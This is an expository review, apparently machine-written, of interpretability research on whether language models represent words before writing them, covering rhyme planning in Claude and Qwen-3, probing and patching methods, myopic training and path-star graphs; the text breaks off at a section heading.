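# Do language models represent words before they write them? Telling planning from association in transformers

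## Planning, improvisation and association: what each would look like inside a transformer

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Researchers have asked whether such a model ever internally represents a word several tokens before writing it, and whether that representation influences the words in between. Much of this research uses rhymed verse, and one couplet recurs in it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", which raises the question of when it selected "rabbit".

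The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense after a line about a carrot. "Rabbit" does both. "Habit" rhymes just as well but has less to do with carrots.

The word "settle" needs some care. Lindsey and colleagues had the model take the most likely token at every step, so it returns the same line whenever it receives the same prompt. In one sense, the prompt fixed "rabbit" before the model had computed anything, and that would be true even of a model that chose each word without regard to the next. The more useful, narrower question is whether something inside the model represents "rabbit" before it reaches the last word, and whether the line would have come out differently without that representation.

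### Positions, layers and the one-way flow of information

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. At each token's position, a transformer builds up a vector (a long list of numbers) through a series of steps called layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, write it as h(ℓ, i), where ℓ is the layer and i the position. They count positions from the newline token that ends the first line of a couplet, so the newline is position 0, the tokens before it have negative numbers, and the second line begins at position 1. The newline is a natural place to look for a plan because it is the last token the model processes before it writes "His".

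Each layer has two components, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and attention. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention consists of many attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. A head's attention weight on an earlier position is the share of the head's input that comes from that position. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the current position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It writes one token, adds a position for it, and runs the layers again.

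In a language model's attention layers, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. While the model is writing, later tokens do not exist yet. When it processes a finished text, as in training, they do exist, so a mask sets their attention weights to zero to prevent the model from copying the token it has to predict. The hidden states at the newline are therefore complete before "His" appears, and nothing the model writes afterwards changes them. If a researcher finds something in those states that identifies "rabbit", the model must have computed it from the first line and the instruction above it.

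The same architecture restricts how a plan could work. At each layer, a position draws on what earlier positions held at the layer below. Information at the newline therefore reaches the end of the second line only if attention at some later position, in a higher layer, copies it. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that no attention follows the final layer, so whatever appears there can affect only the next token. A representation of "rabbit" in the newline's top layer would therefore be useless as a plan, though one in the middle layers could serve if later positions use it.

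### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Researchers can't interpret hidden states just by looking at them, so they rely on a handful of techniques. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a future token, from hidden states. Ma and Rui use a linear probe, which computes probabilities over the vocabulary as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix of learned weights, and b is a learned vector. If a probe at the newline predicts the last word of the second line far more often than word frequencies alone would allow, the hidden state contains information about that word.

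In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two texts, such as the carrot line and a line that ends in "fright", replaces the hidden state at the newline in one run with the corresponding state from the other, and checks whether the next line now ends on the other text's rhyme. Steering is less drastic because it adds a chosen vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) obtain such a vector by comparing the average hidden states of first lines with one rhyme to those of first lines with another, and they add it at a single token.

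A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit" or the sound "-it". Researchers commonly find features with a transcoder, a separate network that re-expresses a transformer layer's computation as a small number of active features. A cross-layer transcoder does this across several layers at once. Once researchers have found a feature, they can suppress or amplify it and let the model continue.

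Ma and Rui use different terms for what can be established by reading a hidden state and by changing it. A position and layer hold a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe decodes the later rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They form a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run that targets another rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. The distinction matters because a hidden state can contain information that no later computation uses.

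### Rival explanations of one word

The most elaborate explanation of the couplet is that the model stores a target. On this account, the model's hidden states represent "rabbit" as the end of the coming line by the time it reaches the newline. Later positions draw on that representation, so the model writes "like a starving" in order to end the line with "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes this strategy for the same prompt, with the model choosing the rhyming word in advance and generating each subsequent token so that the line ends with it. The target can include more than one word. Lindsey and colleagues report finding both "rabbit" and "habit" at Claude's newline, which would make the target a short list of candidates.

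A weaker possibility is that the model stores only the rhyme sound, not a word. The hidden state would then specify that the line has to end like "grab it", and the choice of rhyming word would depend on the rest of the second line once it was written. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that the Qwen-3 models, which are open-weight models from Alibaba, represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. These features respond to many word fragments with that sound. Elsewhere the same models have "say X" features, which raise the probability of one particular upcoming word. Finding sound features at the newline would be evidence that the model stored a sound, while a "say rabbit" feature there would be evidence that it stored a target word.

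The model may not need to store anything, because the first line remains available while it writes the second, and attention can go back to it at any time. In late lookup, the model attends to the cue (the earlier word or phrase that makes the later word likely) only near the place where the target word is due. Hanna and Ameisen trace an example in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, which continued the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active. They directed attention to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features were active, and attention heads carried the "-ayed" sound features from there into the second line. The sound features stayed active until they contributed to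 "laid". In the carrot couplet, late lookup would mean that the model wrote "His hunger was like" without representing a rhyme and attended to "grab it" a word or two later.

Improvisation is the simplest account. The model writes each word without regard to a later target and chooses the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues at first expected to find this, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the last word to favour "rabbit". After "His hunger was like a starving", the next word should be a noun for something that can starve, and the rhyme rules out "dog" and "wolf". An improvised line may reach a point where no rhyming word makes sense, but a large vocabulary and flexible syntax make this less likely than it might seem, so a successful rhyme by itself is no evidence that the model prepared it.

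Improvisation and late lookup overlap, because a model that improvises still has to get the rhyme sound from somewhere and could do so by attending to the cue at the last moment. Improvisation is defined by when the model selects the word, and late lookup by where the information comes from and when it arrives. Late lookup is distinct from improvisation when it happens several tokens before the target, as in the Qwen-3 example, because the last few words could then adapt to the sound.

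The remaining explanation is association. Text about carrots tends to mention rabbits, and a model that has learned this will assign "rabbit" a higher probability anywhere after "carrot", in verse or in prose. It doesn't need to represent a particular word it is working towards. Yet association can look a lot like planning. The hidden state at "carrot" may already make "rabbit" more likely, and attention may carry that tendency to later positions, including the newline, where a probe would detect it. "Hunger" and "starving" may also come from association, since they suit someone who grabs at food. The second line would then seem to lead up to "rabbit", even though the carrot had made each of these words likely independently.

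A model could combine these mechanisms. Association could supply the topic and improvisation the rhyme, which would be enough to explain the couplet. How far ahead a model chooses a word can also vary. Hanna and Ameisen describe occasional features in their largest models that favour "night" just before the model writes "in the night", so the model chooses the word before writing it, but when most of the line is already complete.

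### Why a predictable word need not be a planned one

Much of the earlier literature treated advance information about later text as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object with the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the hidden state at "4" could learn to predict "10", three numbers later, with perfect accuracy, even though the model only needs a rule for adding two to the last number. The hidden state contains the number 4, and the probe has learned to map 4 to 10. A model that always writes the same token is a more extreme case, since every future token is predictable from any hidden state.

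The same can happen in a couplet. The hidden state at the newline may contain only the sound of "grab it" and the topic of the first line. A probe with enough training examples could learn that this combination usually ends in "rabbit". It would then predict a word that the model had not yet selected. Ma and Rui raise a related objection to their own probing results. If the newline attends strongly to the rhyme word, its hidden state will contain rhyme information even if nothing downstream uses it, an effect they call passive attention accumulation. They also cite earlier work in which sufficiently flexible probes reached high accuracy by memorising labels.

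Showing that an early representation helps to cause a later word is still not enough to show planning, as Hanna and Ameisen's second example illustrates. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as early as the position of "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the representation helps to cause that word. But the word in between is "is", which the model can predict without knowing the capital of any state. The model has computed "Austin" slightly early, but nothing in the sentence has prepared for it.

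Hanna and Ameisen's example is hypothetical, and it would fail if the representation of "Austin" influenced "is", which they think unlikely. The example is useful because it shows where people disagree about planning. Many people would accept a prepared answer as modest planning. But for Hanna and Ameisen, planning includes working out the steps that lead to a goal, and a computation that affects only the goal word has no such steps. In the carrot couplet, their standard requires that a representation of "rabbit" cause the model to write both "rabbit" and some of the words before it, such as "like a".

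### Three published definitions

Hanna and Ameisen turn this standard into two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a planned token or concept t that meets both. For forward planning, the representation must cause the model to output t at some position n + k, where k is greater than 1, which excludes the very next token. For backward planning, it must cause the model to output a context that "licenses" t, meaning one in which t fits. The Texas sentence meets only the forward condition.

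Maar and colleagues define the same two terms somewhat differently. Forward planning is creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later goal tokens, and backward planning is using those representations to generate the intermediate tokens. The causal requirement belongs to a third term, successful planning, which requires that the early representations causally contribute to the goal tokens and that the intermediate tokens make the goal tokens more likely. Planning is implicit if the representations are part of the hidden activations, and explicit if the model writes them out, as when it drafts an outline first.

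The definition by Nainani and colleagues is closer to a recipe. They take features from a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that re-expresses a layer's activity as sparse features. For each feature they ask which vocabulary tokens its direction most favours, which they determine by projecting it through the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores. If a token that the model will write later is among the top K, the feature counts as a future-token encoding. The researchers then subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the hidden state at an earlier position and let the model write on from there. The feature has precursor influence if three changes follow:

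- the next token under examination comes out differently;
- so does at least one token between that one and the target;
- the target vanishes from the output.

A model is planning, on this definition, when one feature at an early position satisfies both criteria.

Lindsey and colleagues report that when they suppressed "rabbit" features at the newline in the carrot couplet, Claude ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The opening words "His hunger was" stayed the same, so the criterion would not be met at "His", where the next token did not change. It would be met at "like", because "a" replaced "like", the words after it also changed, and "rabbit" was gone. By this criterion, a model may therefore plan at one token but not at the one before.

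The definitions differ on what can count as a target. Nainani and colleagues look for a specific token. Hanna and Ameisen allow a concept, and Maar and colleagues allow any property of the goal, so a whole rhyme family can be the target. A stored rhyme sound that shaped the line would therefore count as planning for Maar and colleagues, but it would meet Nainani and colleagues' criteria only if "rabbit" itself were among the tokens the sound feature most favoured.

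They also set different minimum distances. Hanna and Ameisen use sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", where the article "an" already depends on the noun, as a basic test of planning. Read literally, precursor influence cannot apply to the choice of "an" there, because it requires a change in some token between the next one and the target, and "accountant" follows "an" directly.

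The definitions differ more seriously in what they require of the intermediate words. Hanna and Ameisen require these words to license the target, and Maar and colleagues require them to raise its probability, while Nainani and colleagues require only that at least one of them change. But almost any strong disturbance of a hidden state changes some words, and those words may have had nothing to do with preparing "rabbit". Nainani and colleagues do not present their definitions as complete, and one of their working assumptions is that planning, where it occurs, affects intermediate tokens. They also use a "can't say" category when the intervention reduces the output to nonsense, or when the target token already appears in the prompt, since attention to that earlier token would explain the result as well as a plan would.

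That last exclusion rules out copying but not association, because "carrot" can evoke "rabbit" even though "rabbit" is absent from the prompt. A "rabbit" feature might be active in the first line merely because carrots and rabbits go together. It would still favour a future token, and subtracting it might well remove "starving" as well as "rabbit". Such a feature would pass both criteria, and it might pass the tests of the other two definitions too. Inspecting the feature would not show whether it reflects planning or association, since Hanna and Ameisen observe that the planning features they found, like those in Claude, seem simply to represent the word and are not specific to planning. But if the feature is equally active and influential in a prose passage about carrots, with no rhyme to complete, association is the better explanation. The word's position is also evidence, because a word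 that a researcher injects as a mere topic could appear anywhere in the line, whereas an injected ending should appear at the end.

The forward condition also has a weakness, because late lookup can satisfy it. Hanna and Ameisen regard the rhyme features at the end of the first line as the most likely planning features in a couplet, and they count it as forward planning if steering those features changes the later rhyme. Maar and colleagues reason similarly that without a planning representation at the earlier position, an intervention there would not have predictably changed the later outcome. Both arguments are hard to apply when the earlier position is the cue itself. The word "stayed" has the sound "-ayed" whether or not the model is planning. If an intervention overwrites that sound, a model that attends back to it at the last moment will produce the new rhyme without ever having represented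 a target. An intervention at the cue is therefore much weaker evidence of planning than an intervention elsewhere.

None of the three definitions implies conscious intention. Nainani and colleagues mention "intentional processes" when they introduce the idea, and Maar and colleagues draw a comparison with how people plan their speech, but their formal criteria refer only to internal representations, interventions on them, and the tokens that follow. A model can meet all of these criteria without any awareness of what it is about to write, so showing that it meets them would not be evidence of awareness.

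### Four tests and what each explanation predicts

Decoding is the test that takes the least work and the easiest to overinterpret. A probe at the newline might recover "rabbit" because the model has stored a target, because the state contains a sound and a topic from which the probe can compute the word, or because "carrot" has made "rabbit" likely. The result is more informative if the probe can distinguish "rabbit" from "habit" in couplets whose first lines have the same sound and a similar topic. Even then, it shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

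The second test is to change a hidden state away from the cue, most naturally at the newline, and see how the following line ends. Jacopin separates three claims that are easy to conflate when the result is positive: that the intervention works at a single position and nowhere else, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because the effective position may be the one immediately before the rhyme word, where an intervention simply raises the probability of the next token. An effect at the newline is harder to explain as improvisation, because several words still have to follow and the altered information has to pass through attention to reach the last of them.

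Blocking attention to the cue tests whether the model still needs it. Maar and colleagues did this with a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 3 family, altering the attention mask so that no information could flow from chosen tokens to later positions. To distinguish an early store from a late lookup, one would block the cue only from some point in the second line onwards, for example from "like", and leave the newline accessible. If the line still ends in a rhyme, later positions must have received the information from the cue before that point. The test doesn't distinguish whether that information was a rhyme sound or a specific target word. It also doesn't show where the information was stored, which could be at the newline or at the words already written in the second line.

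The fourth test examines the text itself. Maar and colleagues remove a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then have the model complete what is left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every" from one of their generated lines. They count how often the new ending belongs to the rhyme family of the missing first line. The carrot couplet would leave "His hunger was like a starving". If the model often completes this with "rabbit", the preceding words favour a rabbit even without the carrot and the rhyme, but if it returns "wolf" or "dog", they only fit a hungry animal in general. Association complicates this test because words that share a topic also make one another likely, so a fair comparison would use second lines that follow the same first line but have different targets.

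In the predictions below, "grab it" is the cue for the rhyme and "carrot" is the cue for the topic. Each prediction is for a model that uses only one of the mechanisms, and a model that mixes them would give intermediate results.

| Explanation | Decoding "rabbit" at the newline | Changing the hidden state at the newline | Blocking attention to "grab it" late in the line | Completing the second line without the first |
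|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored target that shapes the line | Works, and separates "rabbit" from "habit" | Changes the last word and the words that lead to it | Little effect, because the target is available elsewhere | "Rabbit" returns often; the words fit it better than other endings |
| Stored rhyme sound, no chosen word | Recovers the rhyme family; the particular word is a guess from the topic | Changes the rhyme; earlier words change little unless the sound also shapes them | Little effect on the rhyme | Many endings fit, with at most a tendency towards the rhyme family |
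| Late lookup of the cue | Works only as far as the newline has passively taken up the cue | Little or no effect; a change at the cue does alter the rhyme | The rhyme fails if the block begins before the lookup | Many endings fit, except where the last few words follow the lookup |
| Improvisation | No better than a guess from the first line | No effect; only a change just before the last word works | The rhyme fails, even if the block covers only the final step | Many endings fit, and "rabbit" has no special advantage |
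| Association with "carrot" | Works, and works equally well in prose without a rhyme | Weak and diffuse effect, because "carrot" is still accessible | "Rabbit" stays fairly likely unless the block also covers "carrot" | Endings from the same topic fit, "rabbit" among them |

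## Whether next-token training teaches a model to compute for later tokens

Every published definition of planning requires an early hidden state that affects a later token, and it isn't obvious why a language model would learn to produce one. In training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it, and the loss at each position depends only on the probability it gave to the next token. Training on this loss can still teach the model to compute for later tokens, because attention lets later positions use hidden states computed at earlier ones.

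### How a later error changes an earlier computation

Suppose a training text has n positions and L(j) is the loss at position j, so that the total loss is L = L(1) + … + L(n). A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To trace where the training signal comes from, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, treat each position i as if it had its own copy of the weights, θ(i). Let G(i, j) be the gradient of L(j) with respect to θ(i), which measures how a change in the weights at position i would alter the loss at position j. No position can influence an earlier one, so G(i, j) is zero whenever j comes before i. Since the copies are really one set of weights, the total gradient is the sum of the remaining terms:

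∇L = Σ G(i, i) + Σ G(i, j), where the second sum covers every pair with i before j.

The first sum improves each position's prediction of its own next token. The second exists because attention at position j reads the hidden states at position i. If h(i) stands for those hidden states, the chain rule gives

G(i, j) = ∂L(j)/∂h(i) × ∂h(i)/∂θ(i),

plus similar terms for routes that pass through positions in between. If the carrot couplet appeared in a training text, a poor prediction of "rabbit" would therefore adjust the computation at the newline, as long as later positions attended to it.

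Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for earlier findings that hidden states contain information about future tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it will help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later, even though the model was not trained to compute them for later tokens. Only the part of the gradient that comes from later tokens' losses can teach a model to pre-cache.

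### Training without the later gradients

Wu and colleagues tested the two explanations by training models without the second sum, which they call myopic training. Each position still attends to earlier positions, but training treats the hidden states there as constants and sends no gradient into them. The weights that the later position uses to read those states are still trained. A myopic model can therefore become good at using whatever information the earlier states contain, but it receives no training signal to make those states useful to later positions.

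More exactly, weights θ* are myopic if, when every earlier position uses θ*, no other weights at the current position would lower the loss summed over positions. Wu and colleagues prove that training without the second sum converges to such weights. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, and so has a single minimum, which is not true of real transformers.

The myopia gap is the loss of a myopic model minus the loss of an ordinary one. A large gap means that good performance depends on pre-caching, and a gap near zero means that breadcrumbs are enough. Even when the gap is small, a particular ordinary model might still pre-cache, losing some accuracy on the next token and gaining about as much on later ones. To check for this, Wu and colleagues train another model that reads its earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model and only has to predict the next token.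 The local myopia bonus is how much lower this model's loss is than the ordinary model's.

They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. The input is a sequence of random numbers x(n), each with a marker indicating which of two outputs is correct. With probability 1 − p, the correct output is x(n). With probability p, it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. Computing sin(10x(n)) at position n doesn't help with the output there, but it lets the model produce a later sum by adding up ten stored values instead of computing ten sines at once.

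Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on this task with four values of p. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary models' losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, and the myopic models' from 0.97 to 1.26. A linear probe recovered sin(10x(n)) from the ordinary models' first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine by itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. The result held even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of stored values are not needed at any later position.

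The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages cut to 64 tokens.

| Model | What it can read at earlier positions | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hidden states trained for both present and later predictions | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Hidden states trained only for their own next token | 3.40 |
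| Local myopic | Hidden states of the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, while removing all access to earlier positions raises the loss by 2.05. Breadcrumbs alone therefore provide about 94% of the benefit of having the earlier text. The local bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model's current predictions are only slightly worse than they could be. When Wu and colleagues compared losses by position, the myopic model did better on the first few tokens and then fell behind as the text grew longer, as expected if the ordinary model does a small amount of pre-caching.

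Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic versions of Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two versions grew with each step in size. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest of these models. The Pythia runs are weaker evidence than the GPT-2 runs because they all started from checkpoints that had already undergone ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how well a model adapts to losing gradients it was previously trained with. Hanna and Ameisen later found more planning in larger Qwen-3 models too, by intervening on trained models instead of changing how they were trained.

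The kind of task matters as much as model size. When Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture on multiplication, the ordinary model solved 99% of problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit factor, and the myopic model solved 26%. They then padded five-digit factors with extra zeros, which carry no information but give the model more positions to compute at. With padding to ten digits, the ordinary model reached 99% on the hardest problems. The myopic model dropped from 39% to 5%, apparently because it could not use the extra positions and had more tokens to search through.

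### What pre-caching has to do with planning

Pre-caching and planning can each occur without the other. In the artificial task, the model stores a value computed from a number it has already read. The value does not represent a future token, and the model is not working towards one, so this is pre-caching without planning.

Planning can also occur without pre-caching. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model that works out the noun early predicts the article "an" better. The benefit comes at the very next token, so it falls under the first sum, which myopic training leaves intact. If a representation of "rabbit" helped the model predict "starving", Wu and colleagues would therefore call it a breadcrumb, while Hanna and Ameisen would call it planning. GPT-2's small myopia gap makes it less likely that such a small model stores a target at the newline purely for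 use at the end of the line, but it isn't evidence against planning that also helps predict the next token.

### Teacher forcing and the path-star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can fail to teach a model to predict tokens whose correct choice depends on later ones. They attribute this failure to teacher forcing, the standard practice of having the model predict each training token from the true preceding tokens instead of from its own output.

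Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned with models that never learn the right next token, whereas the familiar complaint is that errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has a more than 86% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. Such a model has still learned the right next token at each step, and a procedure that checks its output and backtracks might correct its mistakes.

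Their test uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms leave a central node. A small graph of this kind has the edges 5→12, 12→3, 3→8, 5→9, 9→20 and 20→14. One arm runs from 5 to 8 and the other from 5 to 14. The prompt lists the edges in random order and then gives the start, 5, and the goal, 14. The correct answer is the path 5, 9, 20, 14.

The hard part is choosing 9 over 12, since edges lead from 5 to both. A model could follow each arm to its end, but working backwards is easier, because only 20 leads to 14, only 9 leads to 20, and only 5 leads to 9. Teacher forcing makes this reasoning unnecessary for most of the answer. When the model predicts 20, its input already contains the correct node 9, so it can find the edge that begins with 9 and copy the other end. It can get 14 from 20 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed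 to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's involuntary cues.

Once a model has learned the cheat, only the loss on node 9 can train it to do the backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this first node the indecipherable token. A search of l steps, each chosen from c operations, has c^l possible versions, and one wrong step gets the first node wrong just as four wrong steps do. With five operations and four steps, there are 625 versions. The gradient split shows why the later nodes do not help. The model predicts them almost perfectly, so their losses are close to zero and send almost no gradient back to earlier positions.

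Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. Each run used 200,000 graphs of the same shape with differently numbered nodes. The models reached perfect accuracy in training, but on new graphs of that shape they found the right path only about 1/d of the time, the rate for picking one of the d arms at random. When given a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with many arms.

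Two changes to the training support their explanation. In the first, the models learned to write the path backwards from the goal, which made every step a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. The second was teacherless training, which replaces the true answer in the input with a repeated dummy token, so the model has to produce the whole path from the graph alone. On most graphs, the models could not even fit the training data. On some of the easier ones, they learned the task and generalised, and they learned the later nodes first, as they would if working backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a re-examination of the task, also notes that teacherless training did not work consistently.

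It is much less certain that the same failure affects ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it leads models to write stories with arbitrary twists, because a model can learn to predict a resolution from the events before it without learning that the author planned those events around the resolution. They did not test this conjecture or try very large models, and they say the effect on ordinary text is unclear. Verse is probably an intermediate case. A model can learn to predict the last word of a human couplet by late lookup, since the cue and the rest of the line are in its input. The words before it are harder to predict because the poet chose them with the rhyme in mind. But grammar and topic also partly determine those words, so a model can predict them fairly well without anticipating the rhyme, and training may only weakly favor anticipating it.

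### Training targets that depend on the future

A chess network can learn to look ahead even when its training target is only the current move, and researchers can test for this by using positions where the best future moves are known. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. They used 22,500 puzzles that had a known best line of play and that the network solved but a weaker version did not. At the square where the player's second move would end (the third move, counting the opponent's reply), they replaced the network's internal state with the state from a slightly altered board. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest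 effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The comparison with language models is limited, since Leela's attention runs in both directions and Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, and their strength depended heavily on the set of puzzles.

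Some language models are trained directly on several future tokens. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, attach n output heads to one shared network, one for each of the next n tokens. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, than a comparable next-token model. In *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), the model feeds its hidden states back into its input for several steps before it writes a token, and training matches those states to the tokens that follow. This raised accuracy on full-size Sudoku from 12.5% to 35.5%. Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026), in *SEED*, train the last few layers to draft several tokens ahead, mainly for speed, and report that the model then encodes more information about future tokens. Because these training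 objectives directly lead models to encode future tokens, finding such tokens in their hidden states does not show that next-token training produces planning.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared the two objectives using small models with the same architecture. They wanted to know how far ahead the hidden states at the prompt carry information, and whether these also carry information about correct answers that the model does not give. Instead of a probe, which might compute the answer itself, they trained a network to compress a whole block of hidden states into one entry from a fixed list of codes, from which a decoder tries to rebuild the block. They then counted how often the codes for two blocks occurred together and calculated their mutual information:

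I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information is zero if the code for one block gives no information about the code for the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues normalise it by dividing each value by the largest one in the same analysis. The normalised values can show that the prompt is more informative about one token than about another, but they are not an absolute measure of planning.

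To measure the horizon, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the code for the prompt's hidden states, excluding the top layer, with the code for the top-layer state from which the model predicts each later token. In an artificial language with a formal grammar, the normalised value was highest for the first generated token and had fallen to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In a path-finding task, it did not fall steadily. With two nodes to fill in between start and goal, the prompt's states carried more information about the second node than about the first. They suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. This may be right, but the second node is next to the goal, so finding it takes only one lookup in the list of edges. The longer version, with four nodes to fill in, is better evidence because the information stayed comparatively high along the whole path.

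Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the same task to test whether models represent alternative answers. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. For graphs that the model solved, they measured how much information the prompt's states carried about the correct path the model did not write, and divided this by the information the states carried about the decoy. For models trained on the next token, the ratio was 7.60 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. For models trained on several tokens, it was 6.29 and 1.82. The prompt's states therefore carried more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy in every case, though by a much smaller factor on long paths.

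Multi-token training raised accuracy on long paths from 60% to 85%, but next-token models scored slightly higher on short paths (92% versus 88%). Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the objectives across their tests. Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs have only one correct answer, so the next-token models' success on short paths does not contradict their findings.

### Ways in which an unused alternative can become readable

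A hidden state can carry information about an unused path even if the model never evaluated that path as an option. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims: that the state contains information about a possible future, that the model constructed that future while deciding, and that the information influenced the decision. Evidence for one does not establish the others. A researcher might be able to decode the unused path because the state only records relations given in the prompt, such as which nodes connect, because the model retrieved a prediction it learned in training, or because the decoder itself inferred the path from other information.

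Sion's experiments show how easily the last of these can happen. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight Google model, has to choose between two branches of a small graph that have different rewards. A decoder then tries to identify a state on the branch the model didn't choose. Sion's first target was the final state of that branch, but in all 300 pilot graphs this was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. Sion replaced it with a state two steps along the unchosen branch, but the decoder could identify the corresponding state on the chosen branch and find the target by elimination, without any information about the unchosen branch.

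The main preregistered test was negative. Sion counted a success only when the probe was right for both graphs in a matched pair, which happened in 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice, without tracing any path, succeeded in 19.5%. The model may still have had the information, because later checks found that the same kind of probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt.

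A follow-up experiment prevented the decoder from finding the answer by elimination. It used pairs of graphs in which the model's choice and the decoder's representations of the candidates were identical, but the correct unchosen state differed. A decoder given only the choice and these representations must give the same answer for both graphs, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Sion's decoder also received the model's hidden state, but its accuracy of 52.1% was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.18).

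By Sion's standard, the path-finding ratios are evidence that the hidden states contain information about the unused path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' codes avoid the problem of a probe trained to produce the answer, but the prompt lists the edges of both correct paths, so the model could register that both connect start to goal without weighing one against the other. Changing only the unused path would show whether the codes change too. To show that the model uses its information about the unused path, researchers would have to intervene on its representation of that path, which Sion proposes but did not do.

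## Decoding future tokens from hidden states

Sion's experiments had to rule out decoders that computed the answer themselves. Researchers face the same problem when they try to recover later words from a language model's hidden states, and it can be worse in ordinary text, where later words are often easy to guess. A probe's accuracy therefore means little until it is compared with that of a predictor that has no access to the hidden state.

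### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe for the token k places ahead, a researcher runs the language model over many texts and saves its hidden state h(ℓ, i) at a chosen layer ℓ and many positions i. For each saved state, the token at position i + k is the one the probe should predict. When k = 1, this is the next token. At the newline of the carrot couplet, counting each word as one token, the correct answer for k = 7 is "rabbit".

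Training adjusts W and b in the probe's formula, softmax(Wh + b), to minimize the average −log p(correct token). The language model's weights do not change. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and each value of k, and score it on new texts.

The most common score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases where the probe's most probable token is the right one. Top-5 accuracy counts a case as correct if the right token is among the five most probable. When the probe chooses from a short list, such as four animals, researchers often report an F1 score. For the class "fox", F1 combines the share of the probe's "fox" answers that are right with the share of actual "fox" cases that it identifies. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

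The target token in a test of planning should come from the model's own continuation, because a plan can only concern what the model is going to write. A probe trained to predict the words of human-written text may succeed on words that the model would not have written.

### The preceding text as a ceiling

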